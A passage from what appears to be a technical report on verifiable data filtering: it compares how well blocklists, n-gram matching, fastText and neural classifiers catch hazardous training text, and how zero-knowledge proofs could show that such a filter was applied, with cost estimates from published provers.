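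The winning classifier is a pair of models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a study that reuses the method, describes them as having 224 million parameters each, which makes the pair larger than ModernBERT-large. The usual summary of this result, that a model with 224 million parameters beat one with 395 million, counts only one of the two. The middle rows of the table are much better evidence for small classifiers. The model with 65 million parameters beat ModernBERT-large at a sixth of the size, and the pair with 122 million in total came within 0.014 of the best score.

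Rathi and Radford attribute the gains to training on text close to the subject and to a better training objective. They left ModernBERT's weights unchanged and fitted only the linear classifier, whereas O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model. ModernBERT might close some of the gap if it were fully fine-tuned too. These scores are also for single tokens, and classifying whole documents is easier. When Rathi and Radford trained a document classifier on the larger pair, its F1 was 0.941.

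Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. To simulate worse classifiers, they flipped some of its decisions at random before filtering the training data. Flipping one decision in ten, for instance, raises the error rate to about 19 percent. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering significantly less effective, although further errors mattered less once the rate was high.

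Real classifiers' errors are less evenly spread than random flips. A classifier trained without examples of a technique may miss every page about it, which would leave a model trained on the filtered text with solid knowledge of that technique, even if the overall error rate looked acceptable.

A bigger classifier doesn't necessarily make up for bad labels either. Rathi and Radford labeled data with classifiers built on a 13-million-parameter model, then used those labels to train a classifier built on the larger pair. The large classifier outperformed the small one that had supplied its labels when classifying tokens, but did consistently worse when classifying whole documents. A developer who filters whole documents should therefore spend money on good labels before a larger network, particularly when a larger network also raises the cost of the proof.

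### Exchanging precision for recall

Glarou and Jaggi report how much precision one classifier lost as its recall increased on real web pages. They, too, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A language model labelled 50,000 pages, and its labels matched their own fairly well on a sample of 300 (F1 of 0.89). They then fitted a linear classifier to text vectors from an existing neural network. The classifier's best F1 was 0.78.

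The table shows how three thresholds affect a collection containing 1,000 medical pages. The precision in the middle row follows from the F1 and recall that Glarou and Jaggi report, and the last two columns follow from precision and recall.

| Threshold chosen to | Recall | Precision | Medical pages missed | Other pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid removing other pages | 51% | 94% | 490 | 33 |
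| Give the highest F1 | 85% | about 72% | 150 | about 330 |
| Catch nearly everything | 99% | 45% | 10 | 1,210 |

Moving from the first row to the second catches 340 more medical pages and removes about 300 more non-medical pages, a reasonable trade-off by most standards. To catch the next 140 medical pages, the filter removes more than six non-medical pages for each one. Glarou and Jaggi accepted that ratio when they filtered their corpus, and removed 20 percent of its tokens. They also cite earlier evidence that a model quickly becomes less ignorant of a subject when even a few documents on it get past the filter.

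A filter for weapons-related text would remove more harmless text for each hazardous document it caught, because weapons-related text is rarer than medical text. If all documents were the same length, the figures in the bottom row would mean that about 9 percent of the corpus was medical and that the filter removed about 12 percent of the non-medical text. If only 1 percent of documents were hazardous, a weapons filter with the same error rates would have a precision of about 8 percent, close to the 11 percent estimated above for O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist on web pages.

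Whether aggressive filtering is practical depends on how much text a developer has to spare. Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of their token classifier so that it removed between a few percent and half of all training tokens. Aggressive filtering removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some text on other subjects, and a large enough model can learn those subjects from what remains. More aggressive filtering moved the models towards the intended combination of poor performance in medicine and good performance in other subjects. But at any given model size, performance fell in every subject, so the developer has to use more computation to make up the difference.

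The experiment used their best classifier, set to a low threshold, although they present the result as evidence that bad classifiers can make good filters. A poor classifier at the same recall would remove more harmless text, and it might rank some hazardous documents so low that no practical threshold would catch them. The result makes it plausible that a fastText classifier with a low threshold could do well, but nobody has shown that it does.

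Because of this trade-off, a verifier also needs to know a classifier's recall at the specific threshold used. The threshold alone is not enough, because scores from different classifiers mean different things. For example, O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105 and Chen and colleagues used 0.939, but those two numbers don't show which filter catches more hazardous text.

### What is known about fastText and n-gram matching

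FastText averages the vectors of all the words in a document, so it can miss a short hazardous passage in a long harmless one. A dangerous 100-word paragraph in a 2,000-word page supplies only 5 percent of the average. Scoring the page in chunks would help. FastText may also do badly on text unlike anything in its training data. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that filters based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, often mistake repetitive noise for valid text. FastText works differently, but it could presumably make similar mistakes on scanning errors, tables or chemical notation, either missing hazardous text or flagging harmless text.

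How much accuracy a linear classifier loses depends on the subject. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) compared models at sorting leaked US diplomatic cables into sensitive and non-sensitive. The classical models were linear classifiers and a simple probabilistic one, all using weighted word counts, so they are closely related to fastText. The best of them, a support vector machine, had an F1 of 86.95 percent, slightly higher than the 86.51 percent of RoBERTa, a neural classifier. Tuning the support vector machine took just over six minutes.

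A follow-up, *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026), reports that another neural classifier, BERT, beat the classical models by a statistically significant margin. But BERT caught 86.66 percent of the sensitive cables and the support vector machine 86.74 percent, so BERT's advantage was not in recall. ELECTRA, a third neural classifier, caught 87.24 percent, with lower precision. The comparison somewhat favours the linear models, because the neural ones read at most 256 tokens of each cable. Before training, the researchers had to remove classification markings and standard phrases that revealed the label. A developer training a hazard filter should look for similar shortcuts, such as the layout of scientific papers when all the hazardous examples are papers.

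There is even less evidence on n-gram matching. None of these studies tested it as a hazard filter, and no measurement of how well it catches paraphrased text is available. A simple calculation gives some idea. Suppose a writer copies a hazardous text of 500 words and changes each word independently with probability q. The chance that a given run of n words survives is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>, and the text contains 501 − n such runs.

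| Share of words changed | Surviving runs expected, n = 8 | Surviving runs expected, n = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83 | 27 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.06 |

So the filter would almost certainly catch a lightly edited copy. A thorough rewrite would probably escape when n is 13, and might escape when n is 8. Real rewriting is less regular than this, since people tend to keep technical phrases and rearrange the words between them. A lower n would catch more rewrites, but also more harmless documents that share a common phrase.

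O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught at least 97 percent of their rewritten papers. Someone could build an n-gram filter from the original papers and count how many of the same rewrites it catches. Until somebody does, a developer has little reason to rely on n-gram matching for anything beyond copies of known texts.

### The evidence by kind of filter

The scores in this table come from different test sets, so a higher F1 in one row does not mean that the filter is better. Only the three rows for Chen and colleagues share a test set.

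| Kind of filter | Source | Recall | Precision | F1 | Test documents | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | O'Brien and colleagues | 98% | 44–58% | 0.61–0.73 | Biology papers, rewrites, flagged web pages | Recall on unflagged web pages unknown |
| N-gram matching | None | Missing | Missing | Missing | None | No test against paraphrase |
| fastText | Chen and colleagues | Missing | Missing | Below 0.94 | Generated exam answers | Exact score not stated in the text |
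| Other linear classifier | *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* | 87% | Not given here | 0.87 | Diplomatic cables | Not about weapons |
| Small neural classifier | Chen and colleagues | Missing | Missing | 0.94 | Generated exam answers | Unlike real web pages |
| Large prompted model | Chen and colleagues | Missing | Missing | 0.96 | Generated exam answers | Did badly as a second step on real data |
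| Neural classifier, whole documents | Rathi and Radford | Missing | Missing | 0.94 | Educational web pages | Medicine, not weapons |
| Neural network with linear classifier | Glarou and Jaggi | 51–99% | 94–45% | 0.78 at best | Educational web pages | Medicine, not weapons |
| Two-stage filter | O'Brien and colleagues | At most the blocklist's | Missing | Missing | None | Judged only through the trained models |

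## Proving word lists, n-gram matches and linear classifiers

A prover can handle a blocklist, an n-gram filter and a fastText classifier in much the same way, even though they catch different documents. For each one, it looks up entries in a table, then adds or compares a few small numbers. Replacing a blocklist with fastText should therefore add little to the computation needed for the proof. Researchers have built and timed proofs of this kind for virus signatures, network rules and emails, though apparently not for hazard filters.

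### Searching for every term in one pass

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist has 6,178 terms, so searching a document for each term separately would take 6,178 passes. An *Aho-Corasick automaton* finds them all in one pass. It has a start state and one state for each distinct prefix of a listed term, and the scanner's current state shows how much of a term it has just read.

Raymond and colleagues give an example with two words, "this" and "hit". Besides the start state, the scanner's states are "t", "th", "thi", "this", "h", "hi" and "hit". If the text is "thit", the first three letters take the scanner to "t", "th" and "thi". The fourth letter is another "t", and neither word begins with "thit", so the scanner follows a *failure link* to "hi", the longest ending of "thi" that also begins a listed word. The "t" then takes it from "hi" to "hit", which is a listed word. Every failure link leads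 to a shorter string, so a text of 1,000 characters never takes more than 2,000 moves.

A proof does not have to repeat the search. The prover runs the automaton privately and writes down each move as a row containing the current state, the character, the next state, and whether the move was a failure link. It then proves four things:

- The first row begins at the start state.
- Each later row begins in the state where the previous one ended.
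- The characters are those of the committed text. A failure link reads nothing, so the row after it must have the same character.
- Every row appears in a public table of permitted moves.

If the filter forbids every term on its list, the table leaves out the moves that complete a term. A text containing "hit" then has no full path through the table, so a dishonest prover cannot produce valid rows for it. The table may include a failure link only for characters that have no forward move from the same state. Otherwise a dishonest prover could take a failure link from "hi" when the next character is "t" and never reach "hit".

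An automaton that works on characters also finds terms inside longer words. If "rye" is on the list, the word "fryer" triggers a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a space at each end of the term and having the filter treat punctuation as spaces.

O'Brien and colleagues' rule allows a document to contain one term but not two, so the table keeps the moves that complete a term and gains a column giving the number of terms each move completes. The proof adds up this column along the path and checks at the end that the total is 0 or 1. This takes one extra addition per move and one comparison per document.

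The claim must specify what counts as two terms. A page that mentions "levain" thirty times contains only one distinct term. If the rule counts distinct terms, the prover can privately name one permitted term and show that every completed term is that one. If both "sourdough" and "dough" are on the list, the last letter of "sourdough" completes both, and the rule must specify whether that counts as one term or two.

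### The virus scanner as a test of scale

Raymond and colleagues' proof for the virus scanner ClamAV is much larger than a proof for a hazard blocklist would be. Their automaton has 19 million states and 342 million moves. They encoded each state and move as a number and used polynomials, rather than a lookup argument, to prove that every state and move used in scanning a file was on the permitted list.

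A set of numbers such as {1, 2} corresponds to the polynomial (X − 1)(X − 2). One set lies inside another exactly when its polynomial divides the other's without remainder. If the set of moves for a file included a forbidden one, the division would leave a remainder.

The same moves recur many times when a file is scanned, and the division would not work with the repeated factors they produce. Raymond and colleagues remove these factors by using the fact that a polynomial shares its repeated factors with its derivative. The list {1, 1, 2} gives (X − 1)<sup>2</sup>(X − 2), which shares the factor (X − 1) with its derivative. Dividing by that factor leaves (X − 1)(X − 2). Finding the common factor is slow, and for a one-megabyte file it took 663 of the 748 seconds because it ran on a single thread.

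Dividing a polynomial with hundreds of millions of factors is slow too, but an ordinary program file rarely resembles a virus signature for long. Raymond and colleagues found that 96 percent of the files stayed at depths under 40, where depth is a state's distance from the start. Only 22 percent of the states are that shallow. The prover can therefore show that a file's moves are all in a shallow part of the table, and that this part belongs to the full table.

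| File size | Depth covered | Time for one proof | Time per proof when the slow step is shared out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 KB | 10 | 107 s | 38 s |
| 1 MB | 10 | 748 s | 95 s |
| 1 MB | 300 | 996 s | 314 s |

The last column assumes that the servers run the single-threaded step for several files at once. Each of the four servers had 112 virtual processors and 448 gigabytes of memory, and memory use peaked at 880 gigabytes. Over the 54-hour run, the system handled about 3.8 kilobytes of program files per second. The combined proof is 1.96 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 6.5 seconds with eight threads or 16 seconds with one.

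At the price Raymond and colleagues paid, proving a scan of a terabyte would cost about 1.8 million dollars. A hazard blocklist should cost considerably less. If O'Brien and colleagues' terms average 15 characters, their automaton has at most about 93,000 states. Raymond and colleagues' system reads half a byte at a time, which would double that to about 185,000, a hundredth as many as the ClamAV automaton has. The prover would not need to divide such a small table by depth.

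A lookup argument would also help, because it accepts the same row any number of times. It would eliminate much of the work of removing repeats, which took almost half of Raymond and colleagues' constraints. They suggest this change and expect it to make the prover's work independent of the automaton's size.

### Why the fastest results don't carry over

*Reef* (Angel, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) does use lookups. It proves that a committed text does or doesn't match a regular expression (a pattern that can include wildcards and alternatives). Proving that a DNA sequence of 32.3 million characters did not match a pattern took only 14 seconds on a 16-core server.

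That speed is misleading for a blocklist. The pattern concerned only a few publicly known positions in the sequence, so the prover could ignore nearly everything else. When Angel and colleagues switched off the optimisation that narrows the text to those positions, along with a minor one, the same proof took 330 seconds. A blocklisted term can occur anywhere, so the prover has to account for every character. Angel and colleagues recognise this limit and give the example of a pattern that permits only the letters "a" and "b", where the prover has to examine the whole text to show that it contains no "c".

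Their other proof of a non-match, for a nine-character password that broke a strength rule, took 3.1 seconds, most of which must be fixed overhead. Their test on a 1,000-character email is a better guide to how long a blocklist proof would take. It proved that the text did match, but the pattern repeated most of the email, so the prover still had to check most of the characters. That proof took 6.7 seconds.

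Two other systems come from network security, where a user proves that encrypted traffic obeys an organisation's rules. *Zombie* (Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues) tested real rules meant to stop confidential data from leaving a network. *Privacy-Preserving Regular Expression Matching using Nondeterministic Finite Automata* (Luo, Weng and colleagues, 2023) checked a short string against the longest pattern in a popular filter for web addresses.

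| System | What it checked | Total time | Time per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and colleagues | 747 MB of program files, about 110,000 strings | 54 hours | 0.26 ms |
| Zhang and colleagues | Network traffic, data-loss rules | Varies with length | 1–2 ms |
| Luo and colleagues | 128 bytes, one pattern | 0.57 s | 4.5 ms |
| Angel and colleagues | 1,000-character email, one pattern | 6.7 s | 6.7 ms |

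These times come from different machines, and Raymond and colleagues' cluster was far larger than Angel and colleagues' server. Fixed overhead also inflates the times per byte for the short texts. Even so, the systems for general patterns are poorly suited to a long list of plain terms. The size of Luo and colleagues' circuit grows with the length of the text multiplied by the length of the pattern, so thousands of terms would make it very large. An automaton with lookups avoids that multiplication.

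### Two newer systems

*Prezta* (Wei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reduce the computation that the lookups require. It proves that a request to control industrial equipment satisfies an access policy. It uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a prover that runs ordinary programs, so nobody has to design a special circuit for each policy.

An ordinary pattern-matching library builds its automaton every time the program runs, so the proof has to cover the building as well as the search. Wei and colleagues build the automaton in advance and store it as a table inside the program. This, together with faster handling of login tokens and digital signatures, reduced proving time from about 20 minutes to under 30 seconds. Most of the remaining time goes to a signature check that a hazard filter would not need.

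A developer should prepare a blocklist in the same way. The proof would then show that the program followed the table, but not that the table matches the blocklist. A verifier who has the list can rebuild the table and compare the two tables. Wei and colleagues note that a zero-knowledge virtual machine, despite its name, does not necessarily hide its input.

The other system comes from the ZK Email project, which lets people prove facts about emails they have received. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification*, Londhe, Gupta and colleagues wrote the same pattern matcher for two proving systems. One lacks lookups, so its circuit compares each move with every row of the table. The other looks up the row directly, which uses about 14.5 gates (elementary operations in the circuit) per move regardless of the number of rows. On a laptop,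 the version with lookups was two to six times as fast as the project's previous system.

Their matcher cannot enforce a blocklist as it stands, because it only proves that a match exists, and a blocklist needs proof that none does. It uses a nondeterministic automaton, in which one character can lead to several states, so a path that finds no match doesn't rule out a match on another path. An Aho-Corasick automaton has only one correct path for each text, so showing that path is enough to prove that no listed term appears. The same kind of lookup would work for this automaton.

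Londhe and colleagues' timings imply that the laptop proved about 39,000 gates per second. At one or two moves per byte, it would scan between 1.3 and 2.7 kilobytes per second, which is between a third and two thirds of the speed of Raymond and colleagues' 448 virtual processors. The real rate would be lower, because the estimate leaves out hashing the text and loading the table into each proof. The estimate still suggests that proving a blocklist check on a modest amount of text no longer requires a cluster.

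### Proving that a run of words is not on a list

N-gram matching can use a sorted list of hashes instead of an automaton. The developer makes the list by hashing every run of n words in the known hazardous texts. For each run of n words in a retained document, the developer then has to prove that its hash is not on the list. An ordinary lookup proves only that a value is in a table, but sorting the list makes it possible to prove absence too.

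Suppose the sorted list contains the hashes 12, 31, 58 and 90, and a run of words in the document hashes to 47. The prover shows that 31 and 58 are neighbours in the list and that 47 falls between them. Neighbours have no entries between them, so 47 cannot be on the list.

To check this with lookups, the verifier turns the list into a table of neighbouring pairs: (12, 31), (31, 58) and (58, 90). The prover looks up the pair (31, 58) and then computes two differences:

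47 − 31 − 1 = 15

58 − 47 − 1 = 10

Both differences must be zero or more, and the prover shows this by looking them up in a table of small numbers. If the run had hashed to 31, the prover could have chosen (12, 31) or (31, 58), but either pair would have given a difference of −1. In a finite field, −1 is the largest element, so it isn't in the table and the proof would fail. Two extra entries, one below every possible hash and one above, cover hashes beyond the ends of the list.

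The prover has to do this at every position in the text. A document of 500 words contains 493 runs of eight words, and leaving one out could let a copied sentence through.

Neighbouring eight-word runs share seven words, so a *rolling hash* updates the previous value instead of recomputing it from all eight. The standard method, described by Liao and Li (2025) in *Zk-SNARK for String Match*, is to subtract the contribution of the item that leaves the window, multiply by a fixed base, and add the new item. For example, if five words have the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5, the window is three words and the base is 10, then the first window has the hash 314. The second is (314 − 300) × 10 + 1 = 141, and the third is (141 − 100) × 10 + 5 = 415. Real systems use a much larger base and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime. Liao and Li implemented proofs that a string is present in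 a text, and left proofs of absence to future work.

A rolling hash is weaker than a cryptographic one because it is easy to construct two different runs of words with the same hash, but this does not help a dishonest developer. If a run is on the hazardous list, its hash is there too, so the proof of absence must fail. A collision can only make a harmless document look hazardous, and the developer can then discard it.

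The hashes must be long enough to keep accidental matches rare. A hazardous collection of 24,453 papers, the size of O'Brien and colleagues' collection, would contain about 122 million runs if each paper had 5,000 words. With 64-bit hashes, a harmless corpus of a trillion runs would produce about seven false matches. With 32-bit hashes, nearly 3 percent of all runs would match by accident, and almost every 500-word document would fail.

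With 64-bit hashes and a table of the numbers from 0 to 65,535, the prover has to split each difference into four pieces. Each word of text then needs nine lookups, eight for the pieces and one for the pair.

Proofs of absence are already in use for network filtering. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier system in which users prove that an encrypted request is not for a blocklisted domain. The system stores the blocklist in a Merkle tree, and the prover computes the hashes from an entry up to the root. This works for a request that names a single domain. A list of 122 million runs would need a tree with 27 levels, and each hash takes hundreds of constraints, according to Angel and colleagues. That comes to thousands of constraints for every word of a document. A lookup argument spreads its fixed overhead over many lookups, which suits a filter that makes hundreds per page.

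For a blocklist, the prover could also use proofs of absence instead of an automaton. But some terms span several words, such as "memory b cells", so the prover would need separate checks for single words, pairs and longer runs, while an automaton handles every length in one pass.

An n-gram list poses a security problem that a blocklist largely avoids. Anyone with the hashes can test whether a document is on the list, and so pick out the hazardous papers in a large public archive. The developer might therefore share the list only with a regulator, or publish only a commitment to it, but either choice has the drawbacks of any secret filter.

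### Reducing fastText to a table of scores

A proof that fastText ran can leave out the averaging and the exponential function, two steps that make it look harder to prove than a word list. FastText averages vectors that usually have 100 numbers each, multiplies the average by a vector of weights, and turns the result into a probability with an exponential function. Averages of fractions are awkward to compute in a finite field, and exponentials are worse.

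Suppose a document contains N items (words and pairs) with the vectors v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>N</sub>. Let w be the weights and b a constant, which may be zero. The raw score z is

z = w · (v<sub>1</sub> + … + v<sub>N</sub>) / N + b

Multiplying a sum by w gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so

z = (w · v<sub>1</sub> + … + w · v<sub>N</sub>) / N + b

Each product w · v depends on the item but not on the document, so the developer can compute it once for every item in the vocabulary and store the result, s, in a table. The prover then no longer needs the vectors. If "starter" has the two-number vector (0.8, −0.3) and the weights are (2, −1), its entry is 0.8 × 2 + (−0.3) × (−1) = 1.9.

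The exponential drops out because the probability, 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), always rises when z rises. A document's probability is below a limit P exactly when z is below ln(P / (1 − P)). The developer computes that number once, subtracts b, and uses the result as the threshold t. Multiplying both sides by N removes the division as well, leaving this condition for a retained document:

s<sub>1</sub> + … + s<sub>N</sub> < N × t

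With two labels, "hazardous" and "harmless", fastText has a weight vector for each, and w is the difference between them. The rest of the derivation is the same.

Take the five-word instruction "Feed the starter rye flour", with invented scores and b = 0:

| Word | Score | Pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| feed | 0.4 | feed the | 0.1 |
| the | 0.0 | the starter | 1.2 |
| starter | 1.9 | starter rye | 0.5 |
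| rye | 0.6 | rye flour | 0.6 |
| flour | −0.3 | | |

The five words add up to 2.6 and the four pairs to 2.4, for a total of 5.0 over nine items. If the developer removes documents with a probability above 0.7, t is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.847. Nine times that is 7.6, which is more than 5.0, so the instruction stays in the training data. If the limit is 0.5, t is zero and the filter removes the instruction. The full calculation gives the same results, since the average score of 0.556 corresponds to a probability of 0.64, which is between the two limits.

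The proof for fastText is almost the same as for a word list with weights. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist scores each listed term 1 and everything else 0, and removes a document when the total reaches 2. FastText allows fractional and negative scores, and its limit grows with the document's length.

The table also makes the filter much easier to inspect, because a verifier can sort it to see which words and pairs count most towards removal. The verifier would immediately notice if a developer submitted a classifier that gave everything a low score, but could learn very little from a neural classifier's weights.

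### The work that remains

FastText's handling of word pairs complicates the proof. A vocabulary of a million words has a trillion possible pairs, so instead of storing each pair separately, fastText hashes them into two million buckets by default, and all the pairs in a bucket share a vector. The proof has to show that the prover used the right bucket. FastText's hash for single words mixes bitwise operations with multiplication, which is hard to prove efficiently, but the developer can store each word's hash beside its score. The proof then only has to cover the step that combines two word hashes and picks a bucket. This takes a multiplication, plus perhaps ten lookups to check the sizes of the results. A developer training a new classifier could replace this step with a simpler hash designed for the proof.

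FastText skips words outside its vocabulary, so a dishonest prover could treat "starter" as unknown and avoid its score of 1.9. The proof therefore has to show that each skipped word is missing from the vocabulary, which it can do with the sorted neighbours used for n-grams. The proof must also count N itself, because a prover who could supply N could raise the limit N × t until any document passed.

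With a million words and two million buckets, the table has three million entries, compared with 300 million numbers in the original vectors. The prover can spread the work of committing to the table over all the documents in a proof.

Rounding is also less of a problem than in a neural network. The prover works only with whole numbers, so the developer might multiply every score by 1,000 and round it. This changes each score, and therefore the document's average score, by at most 0.0005, however long the document is. Only documents whose average is that close to the threshold can end up on the other side of it. The developer can avoid even this by using the rounded table as the filter from the start. Adding whole numbers gives the same result on any machine and in any order, so the filter and the proof would always match.

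The next table gives rough counts of the work per word, assuming six characters per word including the space. The counts exclude the work of hashing the text and dividing it into words, which the methods share.

| Filter | Lookups per word | Other work per word | Work per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist with an automaton | 6–12 | Adding to a counter | One comparison |
| N-gram matching, 64-bit hashes | 9 | Updating the rolling hash | None |
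| fastText with words and pairs | About 12, more for unknown words | One multiplication, two additions | One comparison |

The three filters take roughly the same amount of work to prove. FastText needs at most about twice as many lookups as a blocklist, while the earlier example assumed a tenfold gap. A developer asked for proof would therefore have little reason to choose a blocklist over fastText unless the blocklist caught more hazardous text, which nobody has tested.

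These counts are theoretical, however, and lookups in a table of three million entries may take longer than lookups in a small one. Nobody appears to have published timings for a proof that fastText, or any other linear text classifier, ran as a hazard filter. In the nearest work on training data, Namazi and colleagues prove that a model's data came from an approved source, but they don't run a classifier over the text. Timing a proof for a linear classifier would not require new cryptography. Someone could reduce an existing fastText filter to a table, then time the proofs for it and for a blocklist on the same prover, using a few megabytes of web text.

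## Proving a neural classifier

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) counts about 17 million lookups in a proof that GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model, had processed 16 tokens. That is about a million lookups per token, while fastText needs roughly a dozen per word. GPT-2 Small is less than a third the size of ModernBERT-Large, the classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' filter. Neural classifiers are therefore much harder to prove than word lists or linear classifiers, but provers are improving quickly. The best published proving times for large language models fell from about 0.4 seconds per token in 2024 to about 0.01 in November 2026, partly because of newer hardware.

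### Where the computation goes

A transformer spends most of its running time multiplying matrices. One matrix holds numbers for the document's tokens, and the other holds the model's weights. A prover does not have to repeat every multiplication to show that the result is right. Suppose the token matrix X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix W has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

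To check Y, the verifier picks a random multiplier for each column, say 1 and 10. Combining the columns of W gives 5 + 60 = 65 and 7 + 80 = 87. Combining the columns of Y gives 19 + 220 = 239 and 43 + 500 = 543. If Y is correct, multiplying X by (65, 87) must give the same two numbers, and it does:

1 × 65 + 2 × 87 = 239

3 × 65 + 4 × 87 = 543

If the prover had changed the 22 to 23, the first combination of Y would be 249 and the check would fail.

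The sumcheck protocol combines the rows in the same way, reducing the whole product to a single sum, and commitments keep the numbers hidden. For n tokens and a square weight matrix of width d, running the layer takes n × d<sup>2</sup> multiplications. Checking it takes work proportional to the total size of the three matrices, 2 × n × d + d<sup>2</sup>. With 512 tokens and a width of 1,024, that is about 2 million steps instead of 537 million, although each step uses slower field arithmetic.

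Sumcheck alone can't handle the non-linear functions between the matrix products. These include GELU, which adjusts each number separately; softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions; and the inverse square roots that keep the numbers at a standard scale. The prover looks up the functions' values in tables. GELU and softmax account for only 0.8 million of the 17 million lookups in Yoon and colleagues' proof. Most of the rest presumably check the rounding after each matrix product.

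The prover also has to commit to the model's weights, which it can do once and reuse, and to the intermediate values, which are new for every document. Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of intermediate values it produces grows with the square of the document's length.

The slowest step varies from one prover to another. Xia and colleagues measured several and found that sumchecks took 80 to 85 percent of the proving time in one system. In zkLLM, computing the intermediate values in field arithmetic took 44 percent of the time for an input of 2,048 tokens. Speeding up one step can therefore have little effect on the total time. Xia and colleagues cite a system that made sumcheck about eight times faster but made proving as a whole at most 1.64 times faster.

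### Published proving times

Xia and colleagues collected most of the times below. The A100 and the newer H100 are Nvidia graphics chips for data centres.

| Prover | Date | Model | Hardware | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 0.39 |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2 | Server processor | 0.68 |
| DeepProve | 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million | Server processor | 0.34–0.47 |
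| DeepProve | 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million | Server processor | 0.69–0.94 |
| zkAgent | 2026 | GPT-2 | Server processor | 0.30 |
| *zkLLMPoT* | October 2026 | 1.1–1.5 billion | One A100 | 0.08–0.12 |
| *zkLLMPoT* | October 2026 | 13 billion | One A100 | 0.26 |
| Attestable | 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 0.019 |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 | 0.009 |

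The last two provers are more than ten times as fast as most of the others. Attestable is an Israeli start-up that has raised 20 million dollars, according to Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. Its figure comes from its own blog. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labelled the result "alpha" and measured it on a single sequence of 16,000 tokens. As of 12 August 2026, Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the test, so outsiders could not check whether a dishonest prover could fool the system.

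FlashProve is easier to examine. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that this model wrote a given reply. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports a speed of 110 tokens per second. 杨's *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (2026) reports that Anthropic published the code along with machine-checked mathematical proofs. A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes, and a home computer can check it in 17 seconds.

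The FlashProve result also makes Attestable's more believable. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and 杨 reports that the proving work depends on those 17 billion. Multiplying parameters by tokens per second gives 1.87 trillion for FlashProve and 1.64 trillion for Attestable, so two separately developed systems reached similar rates on the same type of chip.

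Even at this speed, proving takes far more computation than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Xia and colleagues measured an overhead of 249 to 341 times for one layer in zkLLM.

### Why the times do not form a ranking

By seconds per token, GPT-2 on zkGPT looks harder to prove than a model on zkLLM with about a hundred times as many parameters, probably mainly because zkLLM ran on a GPU and zkGPT did not. The provers also differ in security level, finite field and how coarsely they round the model.

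The proving time per token also depends on the length of the input, because part of each proof takes the same time however short the text is. Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on a graphics chip with the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3. Proving took 270 seconds for an input of 64 tokens, or 4.2 seconds per token, and 1,278 seconds for an input of 1,024 tokens, or 1.2 seconds per token. Quoting a time per token without the input length can therefore be misleading by a factor of three or more.

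Published times also leave out different parts of the work. Xia and colleagues repeated one DeepProve test on a server processor and got 57 tokens per minute, close to the published 64. That rate excludes the time spent running the rounded model and recording its intermediate values. With that step included, 512 tokens took 1,615 seconds, about three times as long as they would at 57 tokens per minute. The *zkLLMPoT* times cover only the main operations of the model. zkGPT's time per token depends on an input length that Xia and colleagues had to infer from the size of its matrices.

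Published code may also run more slowly than the published result. When Xia and colleagues ran a reworked public version of zkLLM, each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens. All 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, nearly twice the 803 seconds that the zkLLM paper reports for a 13-billion-parameter model. Developers choosing a prover should time it on their own classifier with documents of ordinary length, and include the time taken to run the rounded model.

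### What makes a classifier easier to prove

Xia and colleagues collected inference times only for models that generate text. They have none for encoders such as BERT or ModernBERT, which read a text in both directions and are the usual basis for a classifier. GPT-2 is a reasonable stand-in because an encoder uses much the same operations. However, GPT-2's final step takes much more computation, since it scores about 50,000 possible next tokens at each position, while a classifier produces only one or two numbers.

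A classifier needs only one pass through the network for each piece of text. If a prover handles one pass at a time, a generated reply needs a new proof for every token. Newer provers such as DeepProve prove the whole sequence at once, which removes most of the classifier's advantage. In Xia and colleagues' tests, a proof for reading 256 tokens took 509 seconds, and a proof for reading 64 tokens and generating 128 took 519 seconds.

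Those two runs probably took about the same time because of padding. These provers typically extend their tables to a power of two, so 192 tokens take up as much room as 256. The proofs were also almost exactly the same size. A 576-token document would take up 1,024 places, leaving 44 percent of them unused. A developer filtering a corpus can avoid much of this waste by packing short documents together, because all the documents are available from the start and no user is waiting for an answer.

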